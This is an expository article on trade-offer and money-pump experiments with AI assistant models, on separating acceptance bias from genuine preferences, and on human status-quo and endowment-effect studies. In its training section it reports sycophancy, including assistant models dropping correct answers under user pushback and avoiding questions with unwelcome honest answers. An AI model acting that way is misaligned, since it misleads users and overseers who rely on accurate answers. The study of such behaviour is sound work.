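# Acquiescence and deference in trade-offer experiments on AI assistant models

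## How a trade-offer experiment works and what an acceptance can mean

A trade-offer experiment tests whether an agent's preferences are consistent. The experimenter gives the agent an item, proposes a series of swaps, and records which ones the agent accepts. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments on people, and researchers now run them on assistant models, which are language models that developers train first on large amounts of text and then to follow instructions and be helpful in conversation. The experiments are of practical interest because a model without stable preferences may be open to exploitation, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues point out in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026). Some philosophers also base claims about the welfare of AI systems on what those systems prefer.

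In one run, an experimenter tells an assistant model that it holds item A and ten dollars, and offers it B in exchange for A and one dollar. The model replies "yes, I accept". The experimenter then offers C in exchange for B and another dollar, and the model accepts. Finally, the experimenter offers A in exchange for C and another dollar, and the model accepts that too. It now holds A again, but has seven dollars instead of ten.

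### The money-pump argument

On the standard interpretation each acceptance reveals a preference: B over A, C over B, and A over C. Preferences like these are cyclic. Transitive preferences can go in a single order from best to worst, so no cycle arises, and an agent with transitive preferences who likes money would not accept all three trades. To see why, write (B, 1) for holding B after paying one dollar, and X ≻ Y for "the agent prefers X to Y". The run then gives

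(B, 1) ≻ (A, 0), (C, 2) ≻ (B, 1), (A, 3) ≻ (C, 2).

A money pump is a series of accepted trades that returns an agent to its starting item with less money. If the agent's preferences were transitive, the chain would imply (A, 3) ≻ (A, 0), meaning that the agent prefers having A and three dollars less to having A. Nobody who values money prefers that, so the preferences are not transitive. The notation follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), in which a stamp collector pays a dealer ten cents per swap for as long as the dealer wants to continue.

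Such preferences arise fairly naturally when the options differ in more than one respect. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955 in which a new professor holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The dean hints that an assistant professorship at $6,000 might be available, and the professor pays him $20 for it because the salary is much higher. The professor then pays another $20 for an associate professorship at $5,500, which is more prestigious for only a little less money. By the same reasoning, the professor prefers the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate one and pays a third $20 for it, ending up with the original contract and $60 less.

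Gustafsson's definition of a money-pump argument is stricter than the story. To support a requirement of rationality, the argument has to show that an otherwise rational agent who violates the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. The agent must have this knowledge because it can otherwise lose money to someone who knows more, which need not be a sign of irrationality.

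It also defeats the simple version of the argument. If the model in the opening run has the cyclic preferences, and knows that all three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the series, it can work backwards. It would accept the last offer, because it prefers A to C even at a dollar. Accepting the middle offer therefore means ending with A and three dollars less, and it would rather keep B. So it buys B for one dollar, declines C, and never completes the cycle. Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. The exploiter first asks for a fee to settle on A at once. If the agent refuses, it can settle on C, and if it refuses that too, it chooses between B and A. An agent with cyclic preferences can foresee that it would choose B over A at the end, so it would settle on C before that. Since it prefers A minus the fee to C, it pays for A at the start, though refusing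 every offer would have left it with A for nothing.

The repair has a drawback for experiments on assistant models. Because a single acceptance completes this pump, a model that accepts whatever offer comes first would behave exactly like a far-sighted agent with cyclic preferences.

### What the inference takes for granted

To infer a preference cycle from three acceptances, the experimenter has to assume that each acceptance expresses a preference, that the items and the fee matter to the agent, and that declining is a real option. None of these assumptions is safe for a language model, though all are easy to grant for a shopper spending their own money.

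The fee is perhaps the most obvious worry. Gustafsson notes in a footnote that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. The dollar in the opening run is only a number in a conversation, which the model cannot spend. If that number has no influence on the model's answers, the three-dollar loss isn't evidence of anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the pump also works only if the agent would always pay some sum above zero for a swap it prefers, whatever trades came before. The experimenter has to guess that sum. A model with a weak but genuine preference for B might pay ten cents for the swap but refuse to pay a dollar.

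A prompt can list "decline" as an answer and still exclude the answer the model would otherwise give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them reply "equal preference" or "depends" as well as naming one of the two. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the replies to the abstract comparisons were neutral. Values are harder to rank than ordinary goods such as mugs, so the share may well be lower for goods. But a model with no preference that has to answer yes or no will still choose one, and what determines its choice may have nothing to do with the items.

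The remaining assumption is that an acceptance expresses a preference. Economists often define preference through choice, so that X is at least as good as Y for an agent who picks X when Y was also available. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give a case where this goes wrong. Someone receives the files of two candidates, A on top of B, and chooses A. An observer concludes that this person thinks A is the better candidate, but the person always takes the top file and never looks at the contents. Manners can have a similar effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a dinner guest called Erna declines an apple because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket. She would have taken it if there had also been an orange, so her refusal is weak evidence of how much she likes apples.

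### Why training gives a reason for doubt

The way assistant models are trained makes polite or automatic acceptance a serious possibility. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually start with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good replies. They then train a separate reward model on human judgements of which of two replies is better, and adjust the language model to produce replies the reward model scores highly. If the people judging tend to favour agreeable replies, the reward model learns to score those replies higher.

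Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what follows. (Sycophancy is an assistant model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or its own earlier answer.) In the idealised case the trained model gives reply *y* to prompt *x* with a probability proportional to

π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where π_base is the probability before this stage of training, *r* is the score from the reward model, and β measures how hard the training pushes. Agreement becomes more common when agreeable replies are over-represented among the highly scored ones.

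For a trade offer with two possible replies, this means that training multiplies the odds of accepting by exp(β · (r_accept − r_decline)). If the exponent is 1, a model that would have accepted half the time accepts about 73% of the time. Some of the difference in reward may reflect the items on offer, but any part that comes from a general tendency to score agreeable replies higher is the same whether the offer is A for B or B for A. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models score agreement with a user's false belief above correction for a non-trivial fraction of prompts. They did not study trades, so extending their finding to trades is an inference, though it seems a modest one because a user who makes an offer is usually hoping for a yes.

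### Four readings of "yes, I accept"

The first offer of the run was B in exchange for A and a dollar. The model may have accepted because it prefers B to A by at least a dollar's worth. The money-pump argument depends on this reading.

The model may instead have been biased towards the word "yes", regardless of the items. Researchers call this a yes-no bias when the decision changes depending on whether "yes" or "no" means accepting the trade.

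Or the model may have accepted the swap to be helpful. The user proposed it and apparently wants it to happen, and the model has learned to give users what they want. If so, the model is responding to the user's wish and would go along with it however the user worded the offer.

Finally, the model may have deferred to an authority. An experimenter who hands out items and proposes trades appears to know how the session should go. An assistant model might take the offer as a sign that accepting is correct, even if the experimenter has no personal interest in the outcome.

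There is some evidence that helpfulness and deference have separate sources in language models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to follow 13 versions of open models through the stages of training. When they placed someone's claim about the answer before the question, even the base models, which had had no assistant training, gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. When the user instead objected to an answer without giving a reason ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), base models largely kept their answer, while every version with assistant training abandoned it more often than its base model did. Respect for a source's standing thus seems to come from the text models are first trained on, and giving way to a displeased user from the later assistant training.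 These were factual questions, and the two tendencies may mix differently when a model decides about a trade.

The experimenter can tell these readings apart by changing the offer. One change is to reverse it, so that the model holds B and is offered A in exchange for B and a dollar. The original and reversed offers, made in separate trials, are called mirrored offers. Another is to keep the proposal but end with "Do you refuse?", so that "yes" now means keeping A. The experimenter can also change who makes the offer, using either a stranger who has no special knowledge and badly wants A, or an expert who recommends the swap but gains nothing from it.

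| Why the model accepted B for A | Offer reversed | Offer reworded | Eager stranger offers | Disinterested expert offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for B | Declines | Says no, gets B | Accepts | Accepts |
| Yes-no bias | Accepts | Says yes, keeps A | Accepts | Accepts |
| Helpfulness | Accepts | Says no, gets B | Accepts | Accepts less often |
| Deference | Accepts | Says no, gets B | Accepts less often | Accepts |

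Reversing the offers is the most informative change to a money-pump experiment. A model that pays a dollar to swap A for B and, in another trial, a dollar to swap B for A cannot be expressing a stable preference, because it cannot prefer each to the other. Likewise, a model with genuinely cyclic preferences will pay to go from A to B to C and back to A, but not in the opposite direction. If the experimenter starts again from A and offers C, the model declines because it prefers A to C. A model that accepted out of yes-no bias, helpfulness or deference also accepts the reversed trades and loses another three dollars. Reversal alone cannot distinguish these three causes, because each produces an acceptance bias, a tendency to accept offers regardless of their content.

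The predictions in the table are for pure cases, and real models are probably mixtures. If an expert appraiser recommends B, that is some evidence that B is worth more, so even an agent with perfectly orderly preferences could reasonably start to prefer it. To measure deference, an experimenter has to make sure that the model already knows everything relevant about the items, so that the recommendation adds no information.

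### Choosing between two items is not trading

In many of the studies cited on the coherence of language models' preferences, the researcher describes two items or outcomes and asks the model which one it prefers. The model owns neither item, pays no fee, and has no trade offer to accept or turn down. A bias towards saying "yes" cannot affect the results, because the model answers by choosing one of the two options.

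*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether models' choices satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a model picks *i* over *j* at least half the time, and *j* over *k* at least half the time, it should pick *i* over *k* at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Any agent that gives each item a fixed score and makes independent random errors satisfies the condition. The language models violated it significantly in every combination of model and dataset, so random error around a single ranking does not explain their choices. This is better evidence of disorderly preferences than three acceptances in a row would be, though it does not show that anyone could take money from the models.

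Wang and colleagues came closer to testing real choices by giving 20 models pairs of tasks or questions and requiring each model to carry out the one it chose. Cycles were rarer in more capable models. The design still has no item to give up and no price, however, and influences unrelated to the tasks still affected the choices. Several models had a large bias towards one of the two positions on the page, which the researchers estimated and removed. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise equal one only about one time in seven. A concern with pleasing the user can therefore affect a model's choice even when there is no offer to accept.

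Researchers can calculate a possible loss from inconsistent choices without making any trades. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes indices of how much money an adversary could in principle extract from an agent whose purchases contradict one another. It also recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since a model playing a collector and then a shopkeeper may have good reason to value the same stamp differently. The model would lose the calculated amount only if it accepted the offers its stated choices imply it would accept. People often refuse to part with what they already hold, and a model with a similar reluctance could make circular choices and lose nothing. A model that accepts whatever the user proposes could lose three dollars a round even if its choices are perfectly transitive.

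## How a leaning to accept or decline distorts the measured loss

A simple formula shows how much a bias toward accepting or declining offers can distort the money lost on a circle of trades. It uses standard parts from the statistics of paired comparisons, but it was built for illustration and is not an established theory of how language models trade.

### A formula for accepting a trade

The formula gives the log-odds of an acceptance. If an agent accepts an offer with probability *p*, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 to 88%, and log-odds of −2 to 12%. For an agent that holds X and can swap it for Y at a fee,

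log-odds of accepting = b(u(Y) − u(X) − c) + a.

- u(X) and u(Y) are the values of the two items to the agent, in dollars.
- c is the fee in dollars, so the bracket is the agent's net gain from the trade.
- b is the agent's sensitivity to value: how far an extra dollar of gain raises the log-odds. An agent with b = 0 ignores both the items and the price. An agent with a very large b takes almost every profitable trade and refuses almost every unprofitable one.
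- a is the acceptance bias. It raises the log-odds of every offer by the same amount, or lowers them if it is negative.

If a and c are zero, this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one player beats another are the difference between their strengths. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to a 1928 work on chess. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes an extension for sport that adds a constant for playing at home. The acceptance bias has the same form, with the offered item as the home team.

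The logistic shape is a fairly safe assumption for language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that it holds exactly when a model answers with a single token (a word or piece of a word) and samples that token in the usual way. The log-odds are then the gap between the model's internal scores for the two answers, divided by a sampling setting called temperature. It is still an assumption that this gap consists of a part that depends on value plus a constant.

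### Two agents whose losses mislead

Let b = 1 and c = 0.5, so that each trade costs fifty cents. An eager agent values A at two dollars, B at one and C at nothing. Its preferences are transitive, but it has an acceptance bias of a = 2. The experimenter gives it C, offers B, then A, then C again, and stops at the first refusal.

| Trade | Log-odds of accepting | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C to B | (1 − 0 − 0.5) + 2 = 2.5 | 0.92 |
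| B to A | (2 − 1 − 0.5) + 2 = 2.5 | 0.92 |
| A to C | (0 − 2 − 0.5) + 2 = −0.5 | 0.38 |

The agent completes the circle with a probability of 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.38, or about 32%, and then holds C again with $1.50 less. The bias has most of its effect at the last trade, where the agent pays fifty cents to exchange its favourite item for a worthless one. Without the bias, it would accept that trade about 8% of the time instead of 38%.

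A reluctant agent has cyclic preferences and a bias of a = −2. No single set of values can describe its preferences, so a separate value for each trade replaces the difference u(Y) − u(X): +1 for C to B, B to A and A to C, and −1 for the reverse trades. Each step round the circle then has log-odds of 1 − 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, or a probability of 0.18, so the agent completes the circle about 0.6% of the time.

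Anyone who ranks the two by money lost will conclude that the eager agent is the incoherent one, by a factor of about fifty. That is the wrong way round. The chance of completing the circle for other combinations shows where the mistake comes from:

| Preferences | a = −2 | a = 0 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive (A 2, B 1, C 0) | 0.04% | 2.9% | 32% |
| Cyclic (+1 at each step) | 0.6% | 24% | 79% |

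Within each column the cyclic agent loses more, so money lost would rank two agents correctly if they had the same bias and the same sensitivity. But the bias has a much larger effect than the preferences. Raising a from −2 to 2 multiplies the transitive agent's chance of completing the circle by nearly 900, while replacing transitive preferences with cyclic ones multiplies it by at most 17.

Two real models can differ in this way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models that must decide whether a request needs a software tool. Gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. Yet their balanced accuracies are almost identical, at 0.65 and 0.64. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, the two models have similar sensitivity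 but different criteria, meaning that they need different amounts of evidence before they act. The size of the corresponding bias in trades has to be measured.

A low loss can be as misleading as a high one. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) tested small instruction-tuned models for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to whoever accepts them. The average incoherence was negligible, partly because a "confidently degenerate responder" automatically passes several of the checks, including the one for transitivity. Similarly, a model that declines every trade passes a money-pump test whatever its preferences.

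### Separating bias from preference with mirrored offers

The remedy is to use mirrored offers, whose log-odds are

X to Y: b(u(Y) − u(X) − c) + a

Y to X: b(u(X) − u(Y) − c) + a.

The difference in value changes sign between the two lines, but the fee and the bias do not. Averaging the two lines therefore cancels the difference in value and leaves a − bc. Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result cancels the bias and the fee, and leaves b(u(Y) − u(X)).

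| Agent | Trade | Log-odds | Log-odds of mirrored offer | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | C to B | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Eager | B to A | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Eager | A to C | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Reluctant | Each of the three | −1.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | 1 |

The half-differences recover the eager agent's values exactly: B is worth one dollar more than C, A is worth one dollar more than B, and C is worth two dollars less than A. For the reluctant agent, they recover a gain of one dollar at every step, even though it refuses most of the offers.

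Buchanan and Foster apply this correction to a different bias. They asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios labelled A and B, then swapped the labels and asked again. Taking half the difference between the two log-odds removes any constant preference for a label. Signal detection uses the same arithmetic. The difference between two transformed response rates gives the sensitivity, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives the criterion.

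Half the sum combines every reason for accepting that is unrelated to the items, including a yes-no bias. Rewording the offer to end with "Do you refuse?" can separate that bias from the other reasons. Suppose a bias toward "yes" adds *w* to the log-odds of accepting under the usual wording. It then subtracts *w* under the reversed wording, so half the difference between the two log-odds is *w*, and their average is free of it. Dong and colleagues use reversed questions to separate a preference for the word "no" from a real reluctance to act.

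These calculations need log-odds because the same bias changes different probabilities by different amounts. A log-odds bias of 2 raises an acceptance rate of 50% to 88%, but raises a rate of 92% only to 99%. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures departures from a single ranking on the log-odds scale for the same reason.

Even if the logistic formula is wrong, the experimenter can still trust the direction of each preference, which requires fewer assumptions than its size. As Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*, a response bias shifts the criterion for all items alike and so cannot reverse their order. If the agent accepts B for C more often than C for B, a constant bias cannot be the cause.

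### Adding up the differences round a circle

For any agent with a single value scale, the half-differences round a circle add up to zero:

b(u(B) − u(C)) + b(u(A) − u(B)) + b(u(C) − u(A)) = 0.

Each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The eager agent's half-differences are 1, 1 and −2, so its sum is zero even though it loses money. The reluctant agent's sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the sums rank the two agents correctly.

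Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, prove the converse for sports tournaments: if the log-odds add up to zero around every circle, a single set of ratings accounts for all of them. They call such a tournament "arbitrage free", by analogy with a currency market in which nobody can make money by changing dollars into euros, then yen, then back into dollars. An experimenter with more than three items has to check every circle, unless all pairs have been compared, in which case checking every group of three is enough.

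The sum tests whether the agent's preferences fit a single value scale, which is a stricter condition than transitivity, so an agent can have a nonzero sum without having a preference cycle. Suppose the half-differences are 1, 1 and −1. The agent ranks A above B, B above C and A above C, which is a transitive order, but its preference for A over C is weaker than the other two preferences imply. In a cycle, all three half-differences must have the same sign, as the reluctant agent's do.

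Strang and colleagues also split a set of comparisons into a part that fits a single scale and a part that is circular. With three items, the circular part of each step is the sum of the steps divided by three, and the remainder fits the scale. The half-differences 1, 1 and −1 have a circular part of ⅓ at each step, which leaves ⅔, ⅔ and −4⁄3 for the scale. The reluctant agent's preferences are entirely circular, since subtracting the circular part, 1, from each step leaves 0.

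Each model's sum scales with its own b, so a fair comparison between models divides each sum by that b, which converts it to dollars and requires a separate estimate of b. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, a one-point gain in a portfolio's value moved the score gap by 1.48 in Gemma 4 31B and by 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. If b varied as much for trades, equally circular preferences would give one model a sum almost forty times the other's. Training can change the scale too. When Laubrock told models how common a certain kind of text was, base models moved their log-odds by less than the information warranted and most post-trained models by more.

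### What a null trade identifies

A null trade, an offer to swap A for an identical A, can supply that estimate. The values cancel, so the formula reduces to

log-odds of accepting = a − bc.

This equals half the sum of the log-odds for two mirrored offers, but it requires only one offer. At a fee of fifty cents, the eager agent accepts a null trade 82% of the time and the reluctant agent 8% of the time. If the null trade is free, the log-odds of accepting it are a. Adding a fee of c lowers the log-odds by bc, so dividing the drop by c gives b. If the drop is zero, the fee has no influence on the answers.

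Null trades also provide a baseline for the loss, because three in a row at fifty cents each cost as much as one round of the circle. The eager agent accepts all three about 55% of the time, compared with 32% for the real circle, so it loses money more often when it has nothing to gain. The reluctant agent accepts all three only 0.04% of the time. Its rate for the real circle is higher, at 0.6%, because the items do attract it. But null trades alone don't measure preferences between different items, and an agent with cyclic preferences can decline every one.

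Buchanan and Foster's data include 170 menus in which both portfolios were the same, the closest they come to a null trade. They score each model from 0, if it always picks the same label, to 1, if it splits its choices evenly. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000 and Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001, so both almost always picked the same label. After the researchers used mirrored menus to remove the label effect, the two models' choices were transitive in 100% and 98%, respectively, of the groups of three that could be scored. A model can evidently have both a very strong bias and orderly preferences, as the eager agent does.

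The researchers add that the models followed the label only when the portfolios were identical. The bias may be smaller on ordinary menus, or it may just be too weak to overturn a clear difference in value. The distinction matters for trades because a null trade is an odd thing to propose, and a model may treat it as a trick question. A useful test is to compare the null trade's log-odds with half the sum of the log-odds from mirrored offers at the same fee. If the two differ, the bias is not the constant that the formula assumes.

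### When the bias is not constant

Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires. To separate a trait from acquiescence, they word half the items so that agreement indicates more of the trait and half so that it indicates less. As *Measuring single constructs by single items* notes, this removes acquiescence completely only if people are equally prone to agree with both kinds of item, which is unlikely. Mirrored offers depend on a similar assumption.

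Some violations don't affect the circle sum. Suppose the agent has an extra bias of $1 toward accepting whenever B is the item on offer. The half-difference for C to B rises by $0.50 and the one for B to A falls by $0.50, so the sum doesn't change. The experimenter will overestimate the value of B by $0.50 but won't find a false cycle. A bias that varies with the fee also leaves the sum unchanged if both mirrored offers carry the same fee, but it makes the estimate of b from null trades at different prices unreliable.

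A bias that depends on the direction of the trade is much more serious. If the eager agent has a bias of 2 on the three offers that make up the circle and none on their mirror images, its half-differences become 2, 2 and −1. These add up to 3, the same as for the reluctant agent. The signs still reveal an order, but the sum no longer measures the loss. An experimenter could cause this by accident, by writing a more persuasive pitch for the trades in one direction. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a statistical model in which recorded features of each pair can account for some of the circular part. The model can't account for features that the experimenter didn't record.

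Earlier answers in the same conversation can have a similar effect. In a money pump that stops at the first refusal, every offer after the first follows an acceptance, so if a model tends to repeat its answers, its bias toward accepting grows as the trades continue. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models judge code, forum comments and meals after a run of earlier answers that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The history moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on items the model was unsure about. Runs of "no" had a stronger effect than runs of "yes".

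Near 50%, a shift of five points changes the log-odds by 0.2, which is small compared with the biases in the two examples. But Temkit's shortest run was five answers, and a three-step circle has only one or two earlier acceptances, so the size of the effect in such a circle is a guess. The effect may also be larger for trades than for judgements of code. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept the question fixed, varied what came before it, and found more carry-over for sycophancy and refusal than for factual errors. Accepting a user's offer is probably closer to sycophancy and refusal. Starting a new conversation for each offer removes the carry-over.

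Acceptance rates of 0% or 100% cause a different problem, because their log-odds are infinite. Small samples will often produce these rates. For example, the eager agent accepts B for C 92% of the time, so it will accept in all of twenty trials about one time in five. A common fix is to add half an acceptance and half a refusal to the counts, which here gives log-odds of 3.7 when the true figure is 2.5. The same fix gives 6.0 for two hundred acceptances out of two hundred, so the result depends heavily on the number of trials.

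For open models, the experimenter can avoid sampling by reading the log-odds from the scores for "yes" and "no", as Buchanan and Foster do for labels. For closed models, a higher fee may bring acceptance rates down from near 100%. A two-dollar fee cancels the eager agent's bias, so its log-odds for the three trades are 1, 1 and −2. If a model accepts every trade whatever the fee, its answers give no information about its preferences, including whether they are orderly.

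The formula already includes ordinary random noise in choice. But if a model sometimes ignores the offer and picks an answer at random, the log-odds shrink unevenly, and the circle sum is no longer exactly zero even for an agent with a single value scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* includes this kind of random answering in its own equations.

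## Human reluctance to trade and the money pumps tried on people

People usually keep what they have when someone proposes a swap. Economists and psychologists describe two forms of this habit: status-quo bias, which is preferring an option because it is the current one, and the endowment effect, which is valuing an item more because one owns it. Either one gives a person a negative acceptance bias, which makes a money pump less likely to work on them. Researchers who adopt the money pump from studies of people are therefore using a test that is usually distorted towards refusal in those studies.

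### Staying with the current option

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, most of them in business school, an unpaid questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, the student has inherited money from a great uncle and chooses between a moderate-risk share, a high-risk share, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the inheritance is cash. In the other versions, much of it is already in one of the four investments, and the student decides whether to move it at no significant cost. Each student saw only one version of each question, so the comparison is between groups.

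Across all the questions, if a fraction N of students chose an option in the neutral version, the fractions in the other versions were roughly

- 0.17 + 0.83N when that option was the status quo
- 0.83N when some other option was.

Two equally popular options therefore split about 59 to 41 in favour of the status quo. With four equally popular options, the status quo gets about 38% and each of the others about 21%. These figures would result if 17% of the students kept whatever they had and the rest ignored the status quo, but a mild leaning towards it among all the students would look similar.

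One of the questions comes close to a pair of mirrored offers. Some students imagined running a firm in an older building and said how much more rent they would pay to move to a newer, better located one. Others imagined starting in the newer building and said how large a rent cut they would need to move to the older one. The first group valued the difference between the buildings at about 10% of the rent and the second at 22%, calculated on the same base.

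Imaginary decisions are weak evidence about real ones, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at the health insurance of Harvard employees, who could change plans every year. New employees had no current plan to keep, so they serve as a comparison group. In 1986, 9.8% of them chose the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 31% of all other employees. Age explains part of the difference, because older people liked that plan better. But within each age group, long-serving employees were about two to four times as likely as recent arrivals to have it.

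The questionnaire results have replicated fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the scenarios in preregistered tests on two samples of just over 300 Americans each, and found strong support for the bias in three.

### Mugs, chocolate and tokens

In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave 76 students a coffee mug each and had them fill in a short questionnaire. An experimenter then showed them a large bar of Swiss chocolate and offered it in exchange for the mug. Anyone who wanted to swap held up a coloured sheet marked "trade", and the experimenters made the exchange immediately. Only 11% swapped. Another 87 students started with the chocolate, and 10% swapped it for a mug. A third group of 55 students started with neither and chose between them, and 56% took the mug.

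These mirrored offers carried no fee, so the acceptance bias is half the sum of the two log-odds. Acceptance rates of 11% and 10% have log-odds of −2.1 and −2.2, which gives a bias of about −2.1. This is close to the imaginary reluctant agent's −2 and much stronger than the −0.3 that Samuelson and Zeckhauser's figures imply for two equally popular options. Half the difference is only 0.05, so the students as a group had almost no preference between the two goods, which fits the nearly even split among those who chose freely. No student received both offers, so the estimate describes the class and not any one student. Reluctance this strong would make money pumps hard to complete. If a person accepted each swap 10% of the time, independently of the other swaps, one person in a thousand would complete a circle of three swaps.

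Knetsch then repeated the test with money. Some students received two chocolate bars and stated the smallest sum they would take for them, while others received two dollars and stated how many bars they would need in return. A random draw set the price, so students did best by answering honestly. Students who had the chocolate valued a bar at $1.83 on average, compared with $0.90 for those who had the money.

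Students might have misunderstood the procedure or haggled out of habit. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, checked for this by having 44 students trade tokens before they traded goods. Each token had an induced value, meaning the experimenters promised to buy it back at a sum printed on the student's form, so the right choice was known in advance. The researchers expected 11 trades in each of three rounds and observed 12, 11 and 10.

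The experimenters then gave a mug that sold for $6 to every other student and ran four more rounds under the same rules. If owning a mug didn't change how much people valued it, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each round, but only 4, 1, 2 and 2 did. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the median non-owner would pay between $2.25 and $2.75, and the two prices did not converge over the four rounds.

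Selling and buying prices could differ because people dislike giving up the item or because they dislike giving up the money. To find out which, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of choosers, who owned no mug and chose between receiving a mug and receiving cash at each of a list of prices.

| Median value of a mug | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students at Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
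| 117 students at the University of British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers and choosers face the same decision, since both go home with either a mug or some money, but the sellers valued the mug about twice as highly as the choosers did. The choosers and the buyers were much closer together, so most of the reluctance comes from giving up the item and relatively little from paying for a new one. In a money pump, people would therefore hesitate mainly because they would have to give up the item they hold, and lowering the fee would not do much to make them trade.

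According to Kahneman and colleagues, a token is worth exactly what the experimenter will pay for it, so people who exchange it for a larger sum feel no loss and should not be reluctant to trade. The same should be true of goods that people hold only to resell. The researchers also had the impression, from informal pilots, that reluctance to trade was more consistent when people physically received the object than when they had a right to receive it later. An assistant model's item exists only as words in a prompt, so the model has much less in its possession than a person with a mug on the desk.

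### Preference or procedure

Kahneman and colleagues attribute the effect to loss aversion, meaning that people give more weight to giving something up than to getting the same thing. If they are right, ownership changes what people prefer. In *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) call Knetsch's discovery impressive but reject this explanation of it. They and others found that certain changes to the procedure make the effect disappear.

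The procedure could have affected how many of Knetsch's students traded. The person running the session gave them the mug, and to exchange it they had to hold up a sheet in a full classroom. Some may have kept it because the experimenter seemed to have chosen it for them, or because handing back a present feels rude. That would be a demand effect, a change in behaviour caused by the subject's guess at what the experimenter wants. It would also be a form of deference, but one that makes people more likely to refuse a trade.

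Defenders of loss aversion have a partial answer. In the token markets, the students filled in the same kind of form under the same rules and traded almost perfectly, so confusion is an unlikely cause. An attempt to influence the price doesn't explain the reluctance to trade mugs either. When Kahneman and colleagues told another 59 people that the price would be drawn at random, there were still only six mug trades instead of the expected 14.5. But nobody thinks of a token as a present, so the token markets don't rule out a hint.

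Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tested a different explanation, that people become attached to whatever they expect to own. They treated a mug and a pen identically except for the probability that the participant would end up owning each, and found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce any of Knetsch's effect. Real attachment and the way the item was given both remain possible explanations.

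Experience makes the effect weaker. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, cite a field experiment in which List found that the gap between selling and buying prices for sports cards was smallest among the people who had traded most. This may be weaker evidence against loss aversion than it seems, because dealers hold cards to resell them, and Kahneman and colleagues expect no endowment effect for goods held for resale. Also, people who don't mind parting with their cards may be more likely to become traders.

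Selection can't be the only explanation, though, because Loomes and colleagues saw the gap shrink within an hour. They had 175 students buy and sell two bets in auctions of six rounds each. Many earlier auctions set the price at the second-highest bid or the second-lowest asking price. People tend to move towards the price they have just seen, so these rules raise most bids and lower most asking prices, which by itself narrows the gap. Loomes and colleagues avoided this bias by using the median price. The average gap still fell from £1.46 in the first round to £0.53 in the last for the riskier bet, and from £0.60 to £0.40 for the safer one.

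Why people refuse to trade matters little for the money pump, since anyone who refuses loses nothing. But the reason matters a lot for predicting how another kind of agent will behave, because an agent could have no attachment to mugs and still respond strongly to hints about what the experimenter wants.

### Why insisting on a clear improvement stops a pump

In 2005 the economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok proposed a model of choice that favors the status quo. Their agent scores every option on several criteria and combines the scores into a total that rises with each of them. If it holds nothing, it picks the option with the highest total. If it already holds an option, it considers only alternatives that score at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. It takes the alternative with the highest total, or keeps what it has if none qualify.

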